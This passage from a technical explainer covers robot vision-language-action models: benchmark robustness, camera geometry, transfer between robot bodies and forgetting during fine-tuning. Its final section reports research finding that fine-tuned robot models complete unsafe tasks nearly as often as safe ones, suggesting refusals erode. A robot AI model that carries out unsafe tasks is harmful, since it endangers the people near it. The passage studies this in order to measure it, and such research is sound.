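where J is the expected total cost. The square appears because there are T steps at which the first error can happen, and an error at any of them can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound allows 40 bad steps on average. A robot that recovered immediately from every error would average 0.2. For a task twice as long, the two figures are 160 and 0.4.

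The bound describes the worst case, and real robots do sometimes recover, for example by trying a failed grasp again. An even simpler model shows how much small error rates matter. Assume that a task has 200 independent steps and that a single error ruins it:

P(success) = (1 − ε)²⁰⁰

Over 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step gives a success rate of 82%, and 0.5% gives 37%. If each step is a half-second chunk, as on π0's faster robots, the task takes 100 seconds. A change in the room that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would be almost impossible to notice in any single movement, yet the robot would go from usually succeeding to usually failing. This formula can't predict a real robot's success rate, because steps aren't independent and many errors are harmless.

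Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the robot has reached through its own actions. Physical Intelligence does something similar for π0.7 by including recordings of people correcting a running robot in the training data.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

The standard LIBERO test barely measures how models handle these changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that it reuses the tasks, objects, instructions and surroundings from the training data and moves the objects only slightly. Their version, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction or task, and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% in some of these settings. Moving the objects was among the most damaging changes. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded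 in 38% of attempts after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

The original study made 50 attempts at each task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which later used the same test, made 20, so each of its percentages is based on 200 attempts over ten tasks.

LIBERO-Plus, from Fei and colleagues, is larger, with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks sorted into seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the models they tested in 2025.

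| Change | What varies | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard LIBERO | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera | Distance, position around the scene, direction | 13.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | The arm's joint angles before it begins | 6.0 | 31.9 |
| Wording | Longer, chattier or more indirect instructions | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.0 | 88.7 |
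| Background | Wall, table and floor surfaces | 81.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target that has moved | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is true of some of them. The camera score combines turns of 2 to 10 degrees, which can happen when someone knocks the camera, with variants that double the camera's distance or move it far around the scene. Few integrators would expect a model to cope with those larger changes without training on them.

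Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two groups, those that added objects to the table and those that moved the target. Several models coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target had moved. This fits the salad dressing experiment. The models had learned to ignore clutter, but they had also learned where the target usually was.

### What the 2026 models score

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus, but most still have the same weaknesses. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open model called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard attempts (96.75%) and, without further training, in 8,027 of the 10,030 changed variants (80.03%). The table compares it with π0.5 and two other recent models, in per cent.

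| Change | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | ΔWAM | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.75 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 88.6 |
| Camera | 65.67 | 75.4 | 60.9 | 9.8 |
| Robot's starting position | 60.77 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 59.9 |
| Wording | 83.86 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| Lighting | 94.92 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| Background | 94.05 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Image noise | 90.19 | 89.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
| Layout | 79.08 | 85.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 |

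Changed cameras and changed starting positions make up 31% of the variants but 58% of ABot-M0's failures. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, in simulation, and warn that the seven categories differ in difficulty, so the table can't prove that one kind of change is inherently worse than another. The results also show little sign of compounding error. If it were the main cause of the failures, scores on the long tasks should have fallen the most, but they fell 16.5 points, about as much as scores on the group of tasks that ABot-M0 had completed perfectly.

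The figures for π0.5 come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces the world action model in the next column. *ΔWAM* reports that its model scores 87.8% across all variants, ahead of 85.7% for π0.5. But weighting the model's seven category scores by the number of variants Ma and colleagues counted in each gives only about 83%, which would put it behind π0.5.

*ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of the older π0, which scored 61.0% with changed cameras. Fei and colleagues had measured 13.8% for a model of the same name. A gap this large suggests a robustness score depends on the particular training run as much as on the model's design, so an integrator who fine-tunes the model again may not get the published figure.

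Changes in starting position look easier to handle than changes in camera. Scores on starting positions range from 6% for π0 in 2025 to 96.2% for ΔWAM, so at least one approach nearly solves the problem in this simulator. ΔWAM still fails about four times in ten when the camera changes. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark with two simulated arms, changing the camera reduces its success rate from 92.2% to 19.1%.

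### Why geometry hurts more than appearance

The w²VLA column gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Tsagkas and colleagues built w²VLA to process an object's location separately from the action to perform on it. For the LIBERO tests, they also gave it the object's exact outline in the image, taken from the simulator, so it didn't have to recognise anything. Its score fell by less than two points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, but from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera changed.

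The model located the object correctly in the image but still moved to the wrong place. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that it had learned to map image locations directly to hand movements, and that this mapping holds only for the training camera.

The care-home robot's taller head shows the size of the error. Suppose the table is 0.7 m high and the cup stands 0.5 m in front of the camera, measured horizontally. If the camera is *h* above the table and sees the cup at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, the cup's distance is

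d = h / tan θ.

The laboratory camera, at 1.2 m, is 0.5 m above the table, and the cup is 45 degrees below horizontal from there. The care-home camera is 40 cm higher, which puts the same cup at about 61 degrees. Calculating the distance with the old height gives 0.5 / tan 61°, or about 0.28 m, so the hand comes down 22 cm short. Even a small knock that tilts the original camera up by 5 degrees makes the cup appear 5 degrees lower in the picture and shortens the reach by about 8 cm, roughly the width of a cup.

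No VLA calculates this formula explicitly, but a network trained with one camera can learn something equivalent to it with *h* built in. Dimming the lights changes the colours in the patches that show the cup, but the cup stays in the same patches. Pre-training probably also helps with colour, because the image encoder was trained on web pictures of cups in all kinds of light. But those pictures don't come with arm movements, so the model has to learn the link between a place in the picture and a reach from robot data.

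A camera on the wrist reduces the problem because it moves with the hand and shows how far the gripper is from the cup. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so the wrist view stays as it was in training. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% with a wrist camera and 10.4% without one. The wrist view can also partly replace the external one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera completely, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

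A model's performance also depends on the coordinates it uses for movement. Most VLAs that control the position of the hand use fixed room coordinates, so "towards the handle" becomes a different set of numbers whenever the handle points another way. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the last part of a VLA, so that it first picks a local set of axes for the scene and then outputs the movement along them. The modified model scored 69.7% with changed cameras and 66.0% with changed starting positions, well above OpenVLA-OFT on both.

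### Physical robots in unfamiliar rooms

LIBERO is a simulation of one fixed arm, and models can do well on it by learning its peculiarities. Tests in real homes change everything at once, so they can't show which change made a model do worse, but they come closer to measuring what an operator wants to know.

In Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, performance improved as the training data covered more homes. With about 100 training locations, the model did nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test homes. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each test required the robot to follow three to six instructions in a row, for jobs such as tidying objects and wiping up spills. They describe π0.7's overall success rate as high and clearly better than that of π0.5 and an intermediate version,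 π0.6. But six rooms are a small sample, and repeating the tests in the same rooms would reveal little about how the model would do in others.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 follows the words of an instruction. In their training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they told π0.7 to do the reverse. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the recordings of that task went the other way. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks. It also outperformed them on roundabout requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", and did better still when a second model generated a picture of the desired result.

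Smaller physical tests suggest that simulation may understate the effect of appearance. *ΔWAM* reports three attempts per condition at moving cooking ingredients using an arm with a dexterous hand. A version of π0.5 trained for this task made 73% progress on average under normal conditions and 10% under green light or with a new tabletop background. The ΔWAM model fell from 63% to 60%. Three attempts are too few to measure the drop precisely, but π0.5's result is hard to reconcile with its score of about 95% in simulation when the lighting or background changes. Training on a small set of recordings from a single table could account for some of the difference.

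None of these robots was a humanoid. The closest comparable test on humanoids is Figure's own, in 30 unfamiliar homes, but its overall result of 56% doesn't separate failures caused by the unfamiliar rooms from failures on tasks that are also hard for the robots in familiar places.

Simulated humanoid tests show why the difficulty of a task should be considered separately from the effect of a changed setting. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, trained a simple VLA that averages about 98% on LIBERO. On 24 tabletop tasks for the simulated upper body of a GR1 humanoid, it scored 53.8%, compared with 47.6% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and 37.0% for π0.5. ABot-M0 completed 574 of 1,200 attempts (47.8%) on the same tasks. These tests don't deliberately change the camera or the room, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of controlling two arms, two hands and a waist. Ma and colleagues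 examined one failure in which the hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from the object while the joints followed their commands closely, which suggests that the model had predicted the wrong movement.

### How far varied training data helps

There is good evidence that training on more kinds of scenes helps. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions, and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. A network can evidently learn to allow for the camera's position if its training data includes varied camera positions.

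ABot-M0 shows the same effect on RoboTwin, a benchmark with two simulated arms. Its training data there included randomised scenes, and it succeeded in 4,256 of 5,000 attempts in randomised scenes and 4,294 of 5,000 in tidy ones. A larger network was no substitute for suitable data. When Ma and colleagues replaced ABot-M0's four-billion-parameter language model with a nine-billion-parameter one, its average success rate on RoboTwin fell slightly, from 85.5% to 83.8%, though they trained each version only once.

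Broad data from real robots also seems to help. In the RoboTwin 2.0-Plus comparison, π0.5 scored highest, at 45.6%, when the cameras changed, although it did worse than ΔWAM when nothing changed. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 on data from many robots and homes, while ΔWAM had no large-scale robot pre-training. Figure's home tests also suggest that broad data helps.

Varied training data can do harm if the good and bad examples aren't labelled. Ai and colleagues label π0.7's training recordings with their speed, their quality and any mistakes, then prompt the model for fast, high-quality, error-free work when the robot runs. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in their comparison, because it learned a blend of good and bad technique from the mixed recordings.

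The improvement in Fei and colleagues' experiment was also uneven. Success with changed starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, even though the same software generated both the new data and the test. That overlap also makes the camera result less general than it looks. It shows that the model can handle kinds of variation it was trained on, but a care home will contain others that nobody thought to simulate, such as steam on the lens.

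Changes also interact. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the two changes acted independently. In that case, the success rate with both changes would be the product of the two separate rates divided by the normal rate. For example, a model that succeeds 97% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 86% in different light would succeed about 53% of the time with both changes (0.60 × 0.86 / 0.97).

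In the care-home kitchen, the camera, the light, the layout and the wording all change together. With five settings for each of LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change, there are 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations, nearly eight times the number of variants in the benchmark. Developers can't record demonstrations for all of them, so they rely on the model to handle combinations of changes it has only seen separately. OpenVLA-OFT did this worse than it would have if the effects of the changes were independent.

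## What changes when the model is put on a different robot body?

Moving a camera changes the images that go with a given reach, but a new robot body also changes what each command does. The model in the care-home example learned which commands followed which images on a 1.3 m humanoid. On the 1.7 m humanoid, it can recognise the cup and output the command that worked on the shorter robot, yet still send the hand to the wrong place.

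### What differs between two bodies

The most basic difference is the number and order of the joints. The robot's software usually rejects an action chunk with the wrong number of columns, but it can't detect columns in the wrong order. If the column that turned the left wrist on the old robot drives the left shoulder on the new one, a small twist to level a cup becomes a swing of the whole arm. Makers also differ in which direction they count as positive, so the same number may raise one robot's arm and lower another's.

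The new robot's joints may not bend as far as the original's. When a joint reaches its limit, it stops while the others continue, and the hand leaves the path that the model predicted.

Arm length changes where the hand ends up for the same joint angles. If arm length scales with height, the taller robot's arms are 31% longer (1.7 / 1.3). Joint angles that put the shorter robot's hand on a cup 40 cm from its shoulder would put the taller robot's hand 52 cm from its shoulder, so the hand would hit the cup on its way to a point 12 cm beyond it.

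Some developers avoid this by having the model predict the movement of the hand instead of the joints. In *Rho*, a report on Microsoft's open model for two-armed robots, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) use ten numbers for each arm during pre-training. Three give the hand's change in position and six its rotation, both relative to the hand's pose at the start of the chunk, and one gives the opening of the gripper. Software on each robot then calculates the joint angles that put the hand in the right place for that robot's arm length. But the ten numbers don't specify where the elbow goes. A longer arm reaching for the same cup has to put its elbow somewhere else, and in a narrow kitchen the elbow could hit a resident.

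Hands differ even more than arms. A simple gripper can be controlled with one number, while each of Apollo 2's hands needs 22. A command such as "80% closed" has no obvious equivalent on a five-fingered hand. Even on two similar grippers, the same setting may hold a wet cup with rubber fingertips but let it slip with hard plastic ones.

The camera's mounting can vary between two robots of the same make. *IronMind* (2026), a report by XPENG Robotics' World Model Team on its humanoid model, reports that small deviations in a head camera's mounting can create mismatches between the images and movements described relative to the torso.

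The new robot's control rate affects how fast it moves. If a robot that takes 100 commands a second runs an action chunk made for 50 a second, its hand follows the same path at twice the speed and with four times the kinetic energy.

Delay has a less visible effect. Suppose the new robot takes 100 milliseconds longer to turn an image into movement, and its hand is moving at half a metre per second. When the model's next chunk of movement targets arrives, the hand is 5 cm further along than it would have been on the old robot. The first targets may already be behind the hand. If they are, the arm jerks back.

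The balance controller and the motor loops beneath it also shape the training data. When a 3 kg, 0.6 m arm is stretched forward with its centre of mass 30 cm from the shoulder, gravity exerts a torque of about 9 newton-metres on the joint. If the joint's stiffness is 100 newton-metres per radian and nothing else compensates for gravity, the arm hangs 0.09 radians below its target. A person recording demonstrations sees the hand hanging low and steers a little higher, so the recorded commands include a correction for the sag. On a robot three times as stiff, the arm sags a third as far, and the same commands put the hand about 3.5 cm too high.

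### The same number can mean a different angle

An integrator can get all of this right and still send the arm to the wrong place through a mistake in a settings file. For training, developers commonly scale each joint's angles to between −1 and 1. When the robot runs, software stretches the model's output *y* back to the joint's range:

q = q_min + (y + 1)/2 × (q_max − q_min)

An output of 0.5 is three-quarters of the way along the range. On a joint scaled from −0.5 to 1.5 radians, it means −0.5 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.0 radian. On a joint scaled from 0 to 2.4 radians, it means 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 radians.

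Suppose the integrator fine-tunes the model on the new robot with a joint range of 0 to 2.4 radians, but the installed software still uses the old range. The model correctly outputs 0.5, which should put the joint at 1.8 radians, but the software moves it to 1.0. The error is 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. If the joint is the shoulder of a 0.6 m arm, the hand ends up 47 cm from where it should be.

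A check on joint limits doesn't catch the mistake, because 1.0 radian is within the new joint's limits. Adding a constant correction doesn't fix it either, since the error is 0.5 radians at one end of the range and 0.9 at the other.

The mistake also affects the input, since software uses the same range to convert the robot's measured joint angles before the model receives them. With the old range, a joint at 1.8 radians becomes 1.3 on the model's scale, outside the normal −1 to 1. The model then bases its next movement on the wrong arm position, and the software converts that movement incorrectly too.

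If the range comes from the training recordings, it can change whenever someone adds demonstrations, even on the same robot, so the integrator has to replace the model and the file of ranges together. A simple test is to pass a recorded demonstration through the installed software and compare the resulting angles with the originals before turning on the motors.

### Training on many bodies

If a model trains on a single robot, nothing in the data separates the task from the body. Training on many robots should make the distinction easier to learn, since a task such as picking up a cup stays the same while the joints vary. The best-known early attempt was Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that in 2023 pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, most of them single arms. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team credits that work with showing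 that mixed data helps, but adds that researchers had rarely shown a robot performing a skill that appeared only in another robot's data.

Mixed data creates a practical problem because a network needs inputs and outputs of a fixed size, and robots have different numbers of joints. Rho, for example, uses a common format with 32 numbers for the robot's state and 32 for each action. It fills the unused places with padding and leaves them out of the training error. This format suits pairs of arms but would be too small for joint-by-joint control of Apollo 2, whose two hands alone need 44 numbers.

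NVIDIA's GR00T models have a shared core with separate input and output modules for each robot body. The core can learn what clearing a table involves from all the robots at once. An untrained module's output is useless for controlling a new robot, and an integrator who selects a module trained for a different body may still get numbers that the motors accept.

Google DeepMind's motion transfer method aims to align movements from different robots inside the model. The team describes it as a new architecture combined with a new training recipe. It trained Gemini Robotics 1.5 on thousands of tasks from three platforms: ALOHA (a pair of small tabletop arms), a pair of Franka arms, and the Apollo humanoid. One set of parameters then controlled all three, whereas the team's earlier on-device model needed a separate set for each.

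To test transfer, the team gave each robot tasks for which the training data came only from another robot. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. The full model did much better and sometimes completed the task. Apollo could perform skills recorded only on ALOHA. The team alternated between the competing models on the same physical robots, which helps prevent a change in the lighting or a worn gripper from favouring one of them.

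Motion transfer helped some robots more than others. ALOHA already had plenty of data, and adding other robots' recordings did little for it until the team used motion transfer as well. The Franka arms gained from both the recordings and motion transfer. Apollo, the humanoid, had the least data and gained the most from other robots' recordings, but motion transfer added less there than on the arms. The team suggests that the method may align bodies less well when they differ as much as a humanoid and a pair of arms. For a humanoid maker, this means that arm data is worth having, despite the smaller gain from motion transfer.

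### Human video as data from another body

Models can also learn from human bodies, and recordings of people are far cheaper than recordings of robots. But a human hand has different joints from a robot's, and a camera on someone's head doesn't show what their spine is doing. Converting such a video into robot joint angles requires guessing the movements it doesn't show, for example by assuming a rigid, upright back, and those guesses introduce errors into the training data.

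*IronMind* avoids that conversion by describing every movement relative to the camera. The software estimates the path of a person's hand as seen from the head camera, and it uses each robot's measured camera position to describe the robot's movements in the same way. Numbers with the same meaning, such as the bend of a finger, go in the same column for people and robots. Because the image and the movement share a reference point, a slightly crooked camera causes smaller errors.

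The video also needs a lot of cleaning. People move faster than remotely operated robots, so the team rescaled the timing of the recordings to match robot speeds. Some captions were wrong. For example, clips labelled as picking up a mug showed someone letting go of one.

XPENG pre-trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of human video and recordings from other robots, none of it from the target humanoid, IRON-R01. It then fine-tuned the model on a small set of demonstrations from that robot. On six difficult tasks with unfamiliar objects and requests, the humanoid succeeded 55.0% of the time. A version that described movements relative to the torso succeeded 26.7% of the time after the same amount of pre-training, and a version without pre-training succeeded 5.0% of the time.

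These are among the few published figures on this question from a physical humanoid, and the comparison between camera and torso is fair. However, the test was small, and XPENG ran it itself. The percentages are consistent with 60 attempts for each version, or ten per task, so the 55% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way.

The effect of data quantity is harder to explain. Every version with 5,000 hours of data or less succeeded in at most 11.7% of attempts, while the version with 10,000 hours succeeded in 55.0%. Yet the model's error in predicting recorded movements fell steadily as the hours increased. So an integrator who measures only prediction error, as Robocurve did with its version of GR00T N1.7, can learn very little about whether the robot will succeed.

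Other teams are trying to learn more from human video before they use any robot data. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) pairs recordings of different people doing the same task and trains a model to predict one recording from the other, so the model has to learn what the task has in common across people and places. *Ego-CEVR* (2026) starts with video from human and robot head cameras, continues with recordings from real robots in many scenes, and finishes with a few demonstrations from the target robot. Both methods, like XPENG's, still end with data from the target robot.

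### How much data a new robot needs

The amount of data needed for a new body has fallen quickly, at least in developers' own reports. In 2025 NVIDIA fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 for the Unitree G1 with 1,000 remotely operated recordings, for a task in which the robot had to pick the requested object from two. The table lists this example with later ones.

| Model | Target robot | Recordings from that robot | Published result |
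|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Unitree G1 humanoid | 1,000 | Much higher success than GR00T N1 |
| GR00T N1.7, apple task | Unitree G1 humanoid | 402 | No success rate |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | New two-armed robots | Typically under 200 | No success rate |
| GR00T 2 | Not named | 5 per task | 95% average on 50 selected tasks |

The rows aren't equivalent, because the tasks differ and so does the meaning of "new".

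Docca reports in NVIDIA's announcement that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of those tasks. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Without demonstrations, the average was 40%, according to Infobae. Since the model never completed ten of the tasks, it must have averaged about 50% on the other 40. Five demonstrations of a task came to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on one desktop graphics card.

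The choice of tasks inflates these figures. Infobae, citing the news site TechRepublic, reports that NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the average after five demonstrations was bound to exceed 80%. If NVIDIA had begun with 80 tasks, for example, and the model had reached 95% on 50 of them and 50% on the rest, the average over all 80 would have been 78%. The figures for one demonstration and for none are probably inflated too, since tasks that a model learns easily from five demonstrations are likely to be easier with fewer. The results still show that a few minutes of data can greatly improve performance on tasks the model is able to learn.

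It is also unclear how new the robot was. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* describes the 40% as success without demonstrations on the target robot, while Docca mentions only demonstrations of the task. The difference matters because GR00T 2 had already trained on recordings from several kinds of robot. A robot with an untrained output module would be very unlikely to reach 40%, so the test robot's body, or one very like it, had probably appeared in training. In that case, the result mainly measures performance on new tasks with a known body.

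NVIDIA's transfer experiments come closer to testing a new body, though none of the robots had to balance on two legs. According to the Russian report, a model learned four laboratory procedures from video taken with cameras on a person's head and wrists. The Dexter robot, which has two robotic hands, then succeeded at all four without any remotely operated demonstrations of them. In other trials, skills recorded with a handheld gripper transferred to a YAM arm, and those recorded with a wearable hand exoskeleton to the two-handed Tianji robot.

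Parada reports that Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when the robot's shape, sensors and degrees of freedom differ drastically. Her announcement shows the Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen platforms doing a variety of tasks, but she gives no success rates and doesn't say whether the 200 examples cover one task or everything the robot learns. She introduces the work by saying that moving skills between robot bodies "remains incredibly difficult".

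Bagaria and colleagues argue that a model put on a new robot has to learn both how to control that body and how to do the task. They therefore trained the model Rho on a broad range of tasks on the target robot before training it on the task they wanted. This halved the amount of task data needed to reach a given success rate, which is some evidence that part of that data is normally used to learn to control the body. However, somebody has to record the broad data. If that takes 5,000 recordings and saves 100 on each task, it takes 50 tasks to make up for the extra recordings. Microsoft has published ready-trained versions of Rho for three pairs of fixed arms, so owners of those robots can skip the broad recording, but the maker of a new humanoid can't.

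Neither headline claim seems to have been tested independently, and neither model is openly available for outsiders to test. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on four robot benchmarks, but a high rank on a benchmark's own robots doesn't show how well the model adapts to a different robot. Bagaria and colleagues wrote in September, before GR00T 2 appeared, that without adaptation, existing models still had low success rates on unseen tasks and in new environments. They work for a competitor, but they build the same kind of model.

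### Completing the task is not the same as moving safely

All these results are success rates or scores for partial progress. A tester checks whether the cup reached the tray. The score is the same whether the hand set the cup down gently or pressed it against the tray with 50 newtons, and whether or not the elbow struck a cupboard or the hand passed a centimetre from someone's face on the way.

Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a success rate doesn't show how serious they were. Suppose two robots each try to clear 60 cups a day and succeed 95% of the time, so each fails about three times. One stops short of the cup and waits, while the other knocks it off the table and spills tea on a resident's lap. If a person supervising the test pressed the stop button just before a collision, the results would record that as a failure too, the same as a missed grasp.

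A success rate from a pair of fixed Franka arms gives no information about the risk of a humanoid falling, since the arms can't fall. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 550 joules, roughly as much as a 5.5 kg bowling ball dropped from 10 m. A longer reach or a heavier hand moves the centre of mass further forward and makes a fall more likely unless the balance controller allows for it.

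Google DeepMind ran more than 90% of its test episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a simulator during development, after checking that simulated tests ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots. The simulator is therefore useful for choosing between two versions of a model. Using it to estimate how hard a real hand hits a real forearm would require a separate check of the simulated forces.

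An integrator could collect much of the missing information during the same trials. Many robots already measure joint position, speed and motor current, from which engineers can estimate how hard the robot pushed. Measuring how close the robot came to a person takes extra sensors, but staff can record falls and emergency stops by hand. These measurements matter most after a change of body, because the danger can increase while the success rate stays the same. If the new robot's arms are twice as heavy and move just as fast, they carry twice the kinetic energy into anything they hit, even if the robot clears as many cups as before.

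## What does fine-tuning keep, and what does it erase?

Fine-tuning a model for the 1.7 m robot changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it learned before. After training on a few hundred table-clearing demonstrations, the model may control the new arms well but no longer recognise a wet-floor sign. It may also still have a flaw from the base model that the demonstrations didn't correct.

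### How learning one task disturbs another

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. For each batch of demonstrations, the software measures the error L between the predicted and recorded movements. It then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Only movements count towards L. If a change improves the movements but ruins the model's ability to read signs, L still goes down and the training carries on.

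An example with three weights shows the effect. Suppose the model reads a sign correctly when w₁ = 1 and moves the arm correctly when w₁ + w₂ = 3, while w₃ affects neither. Training starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, uses only arm data, and raises both weights equally until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The arm now moves correctly but the model misreads the sign, even though w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have satisfied both conditions. Training doesn't change w₃, so anything that depends only on w₃, good or bad, works as before.

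Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small added matrices. If W is one of the network's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA.

If W measures 2,048 by 2,048, B 2,048 by 16 and A 16 by 2,048, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% of the 4.2 million in W. Training fewer numbers saves memory, and the integrator can recover the base model by removing BA. BA can change W in only 16 independent directions, which tends to limit side effects. But LoRA doesn't limit how far W moves in each direction, and it fits bad demonstrations as readily as good ones.

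### What the vision-language model loses

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NoTVLA*, used 960 questions about robot tasks, such as which object is the target and what stage the task has reached, to track how a model's accuracy fell during training. The model, from the Qwen3-VL family that also underlies GR00T N1.7, answered 97% correctly before robot training. It answered 68% correctly after 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on robot data, 23% after 200 steps, and none after 500.

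Other teams found similar drops. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model (VLM) it is built on. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL before and after robot training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's PaliGemma with two Physical Intelligence models built from it.

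| VLM | After robot training | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen-PI | Questions about robot tasks | 97% | 0% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Unnamed VLA | Whether an object is in the picture (POPE) | 88.87% | 0.04% | Yu and colleagues |
| Prismatic | OpenVLA | Reading text in pictures (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 | Hancock and colleagues |
| PaliGemma | π0-FAST | General questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 9.9 | Aissi and colleagues |
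| PaliGemma | π0.5 | General questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 8.2 | Aissi and colleagues |

In these tests the models only answered questions about pictures and did not control a robot. The scores near zero probably overstate what the models lost. POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognize the objects. Aissi and colleagues found that π0.5 could no longer describe a kitchen scene in a sentence but still produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot".

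The loss also varies by subject. In *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic on traffic signs, arrows, public-information signs and weather symbols, but just as well on colours. The researchers suggest that OpenVLA still recognises colours because they help with control and appear throughout the robot data, while a laboratory robot arm rarely needs a traffic sign. If the same holds in the care home, the robot could still find the red cup but ignore the sign next to the wet patch on the floor. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging geometry. *MAPS* (2025) describes earlier work in which an image encoder's depth estimates became flat maps with little detail after training on actions.

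Forgetting also affects what robots do. Huang and colleagues trained three models for a shorter and a longer time, then tested them on familiar tasks and on four kinds of altered task, such as doing the steps in reverse order or using a new colour. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Model | Familiar tasks, shorter training | Familiar tasks, longer training | Altered tasks, shorter training | Altered tasks, longer training |
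|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PI | 50.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 25.5 |
| π0 | 43.5 | 56.5 | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| π0.5 | 52.5 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

All three models got better at the familiar tasks and worse at the altered ones. The team hasn't yet repeated the training with different random starting points, so the small drop for π0.5 could be due to chance. But an integrator who keeps training until the success rate on its own tasks stops rising may make the robot worse at handling unusual requests.

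### What a robot model loses when it learns another task

Fine-tuning can also erase skills a VLA has already learned. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports tests of GR00T N1.5 and π0 on a simulated arm. The researchers trained each model on ten tasks in turn and retested it on the earlier tasks after each one. When they trained only on the current task's data, success on earlier tasks involving different objects fell by an average of 75 percentage points for GR00T and 70 for π0.

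Performance on the newest task did not reveal this forgetting. GR00T's average success rate was 96%, which must refer to each task just after the model had learned it. An integrator who teaches the care-home robot to wipe tables and then tests only wiping could see an excellent result even if the robot can no longer clear cups.

When the researchers retrained π0 on a forgotten task, it regained its earlier best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network without pre-training needed 33% to 187%. The weights of π0 evidently still held much of the skill even though the robot no longer showed it. An integrator can therefore restore a lost skill with little retraining, but an unwanted behavior can also disappear from test results while remaining partly in the weights. Later training might bring it back, though the study only tested skills that the researchers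 retrained on purpose.

### Whether refusals survive

Developers train many VLMs to refuse dangerous requests in words. No one appears to have directly measured how often a model still refuses after it is turned from a VLM into a VLA. The closest work, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), reports that such fine-tuning weakens safety alignment in agents that work with images and text, but it does not cover models that control robots.

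*HazardArena* (2026) provides indirect evidence on whether fine-tuning erases refusals. After fine-tuning on safe tasks alone, two models completed the test's unsafe tasks almost as often as its safe ones. π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones, while VLA-Adapter completed 25% and 22%. These results don't prove that fine-tuning erased refusals, because they don't include how often the underlying VLMs refused the same requests beforehand.

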